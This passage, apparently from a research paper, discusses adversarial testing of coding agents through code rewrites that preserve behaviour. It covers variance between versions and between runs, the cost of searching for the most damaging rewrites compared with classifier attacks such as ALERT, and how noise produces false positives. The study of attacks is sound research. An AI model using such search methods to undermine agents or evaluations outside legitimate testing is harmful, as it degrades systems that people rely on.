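where σ² measures how much p_V differs between versions, and ν is the average noise of a single run on a fixed version. For a task with an average success rate of 75% and σ² = 0.04, ν is 0.1475. Twenty runs on 20 versions then give a standard error of 9.7 points, while five runs on each of four versions give 13.2. But a single run per version can't separate σ² from ν, so it can't distinguish the two agents in the example above.

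The other studies did more than sample rewrites at random, but they did not fully search for the most damaging ones. Li and colleagues targeted the files that mattered, but applied the same plan whatever the agent did. None of these studies used an agent's failures to choose the next rewrite, so the worst case for agents remains unmeasured.

### Why searching against an agent is expensive

ALERT makes roughly 1,900 queries per program, each a quick run of a small classifier. Against an agent, each query would be a whole attempt at the task. At Zhu and colleagues' limit of $2 per attempt, the same search would cost up to $3,800 per task, and the researcher would also have to rebuild and test every candidate repository. Even without a search, Mahmud and colleagues needed 2,160 attempts for each pairing of model and scaffold.

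Each attempt would also give the search little information, because it ends in a pass or a fail with no confidence score. The number of steps or tokens might serve as a substitute, since rewrites often increase it even when the agent succeeds. But that number is noisy. When Trivedi and Schmitt ran the same task ten times on the same code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

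Noise can also make a harmless rewrite look like a successful attack. Suppose an agent solves a task 75% of the time regardless of the rewrite, and a search tries 50 versions with four attempts each. There is a 93% chance that the agent will fail at least three of the four attempts on at least one version, and the search would wrongly classify that version as damaging. Running the agent again on the chosen version would expose the mistake, and 20 new attempts would cost up to $40 more per task.
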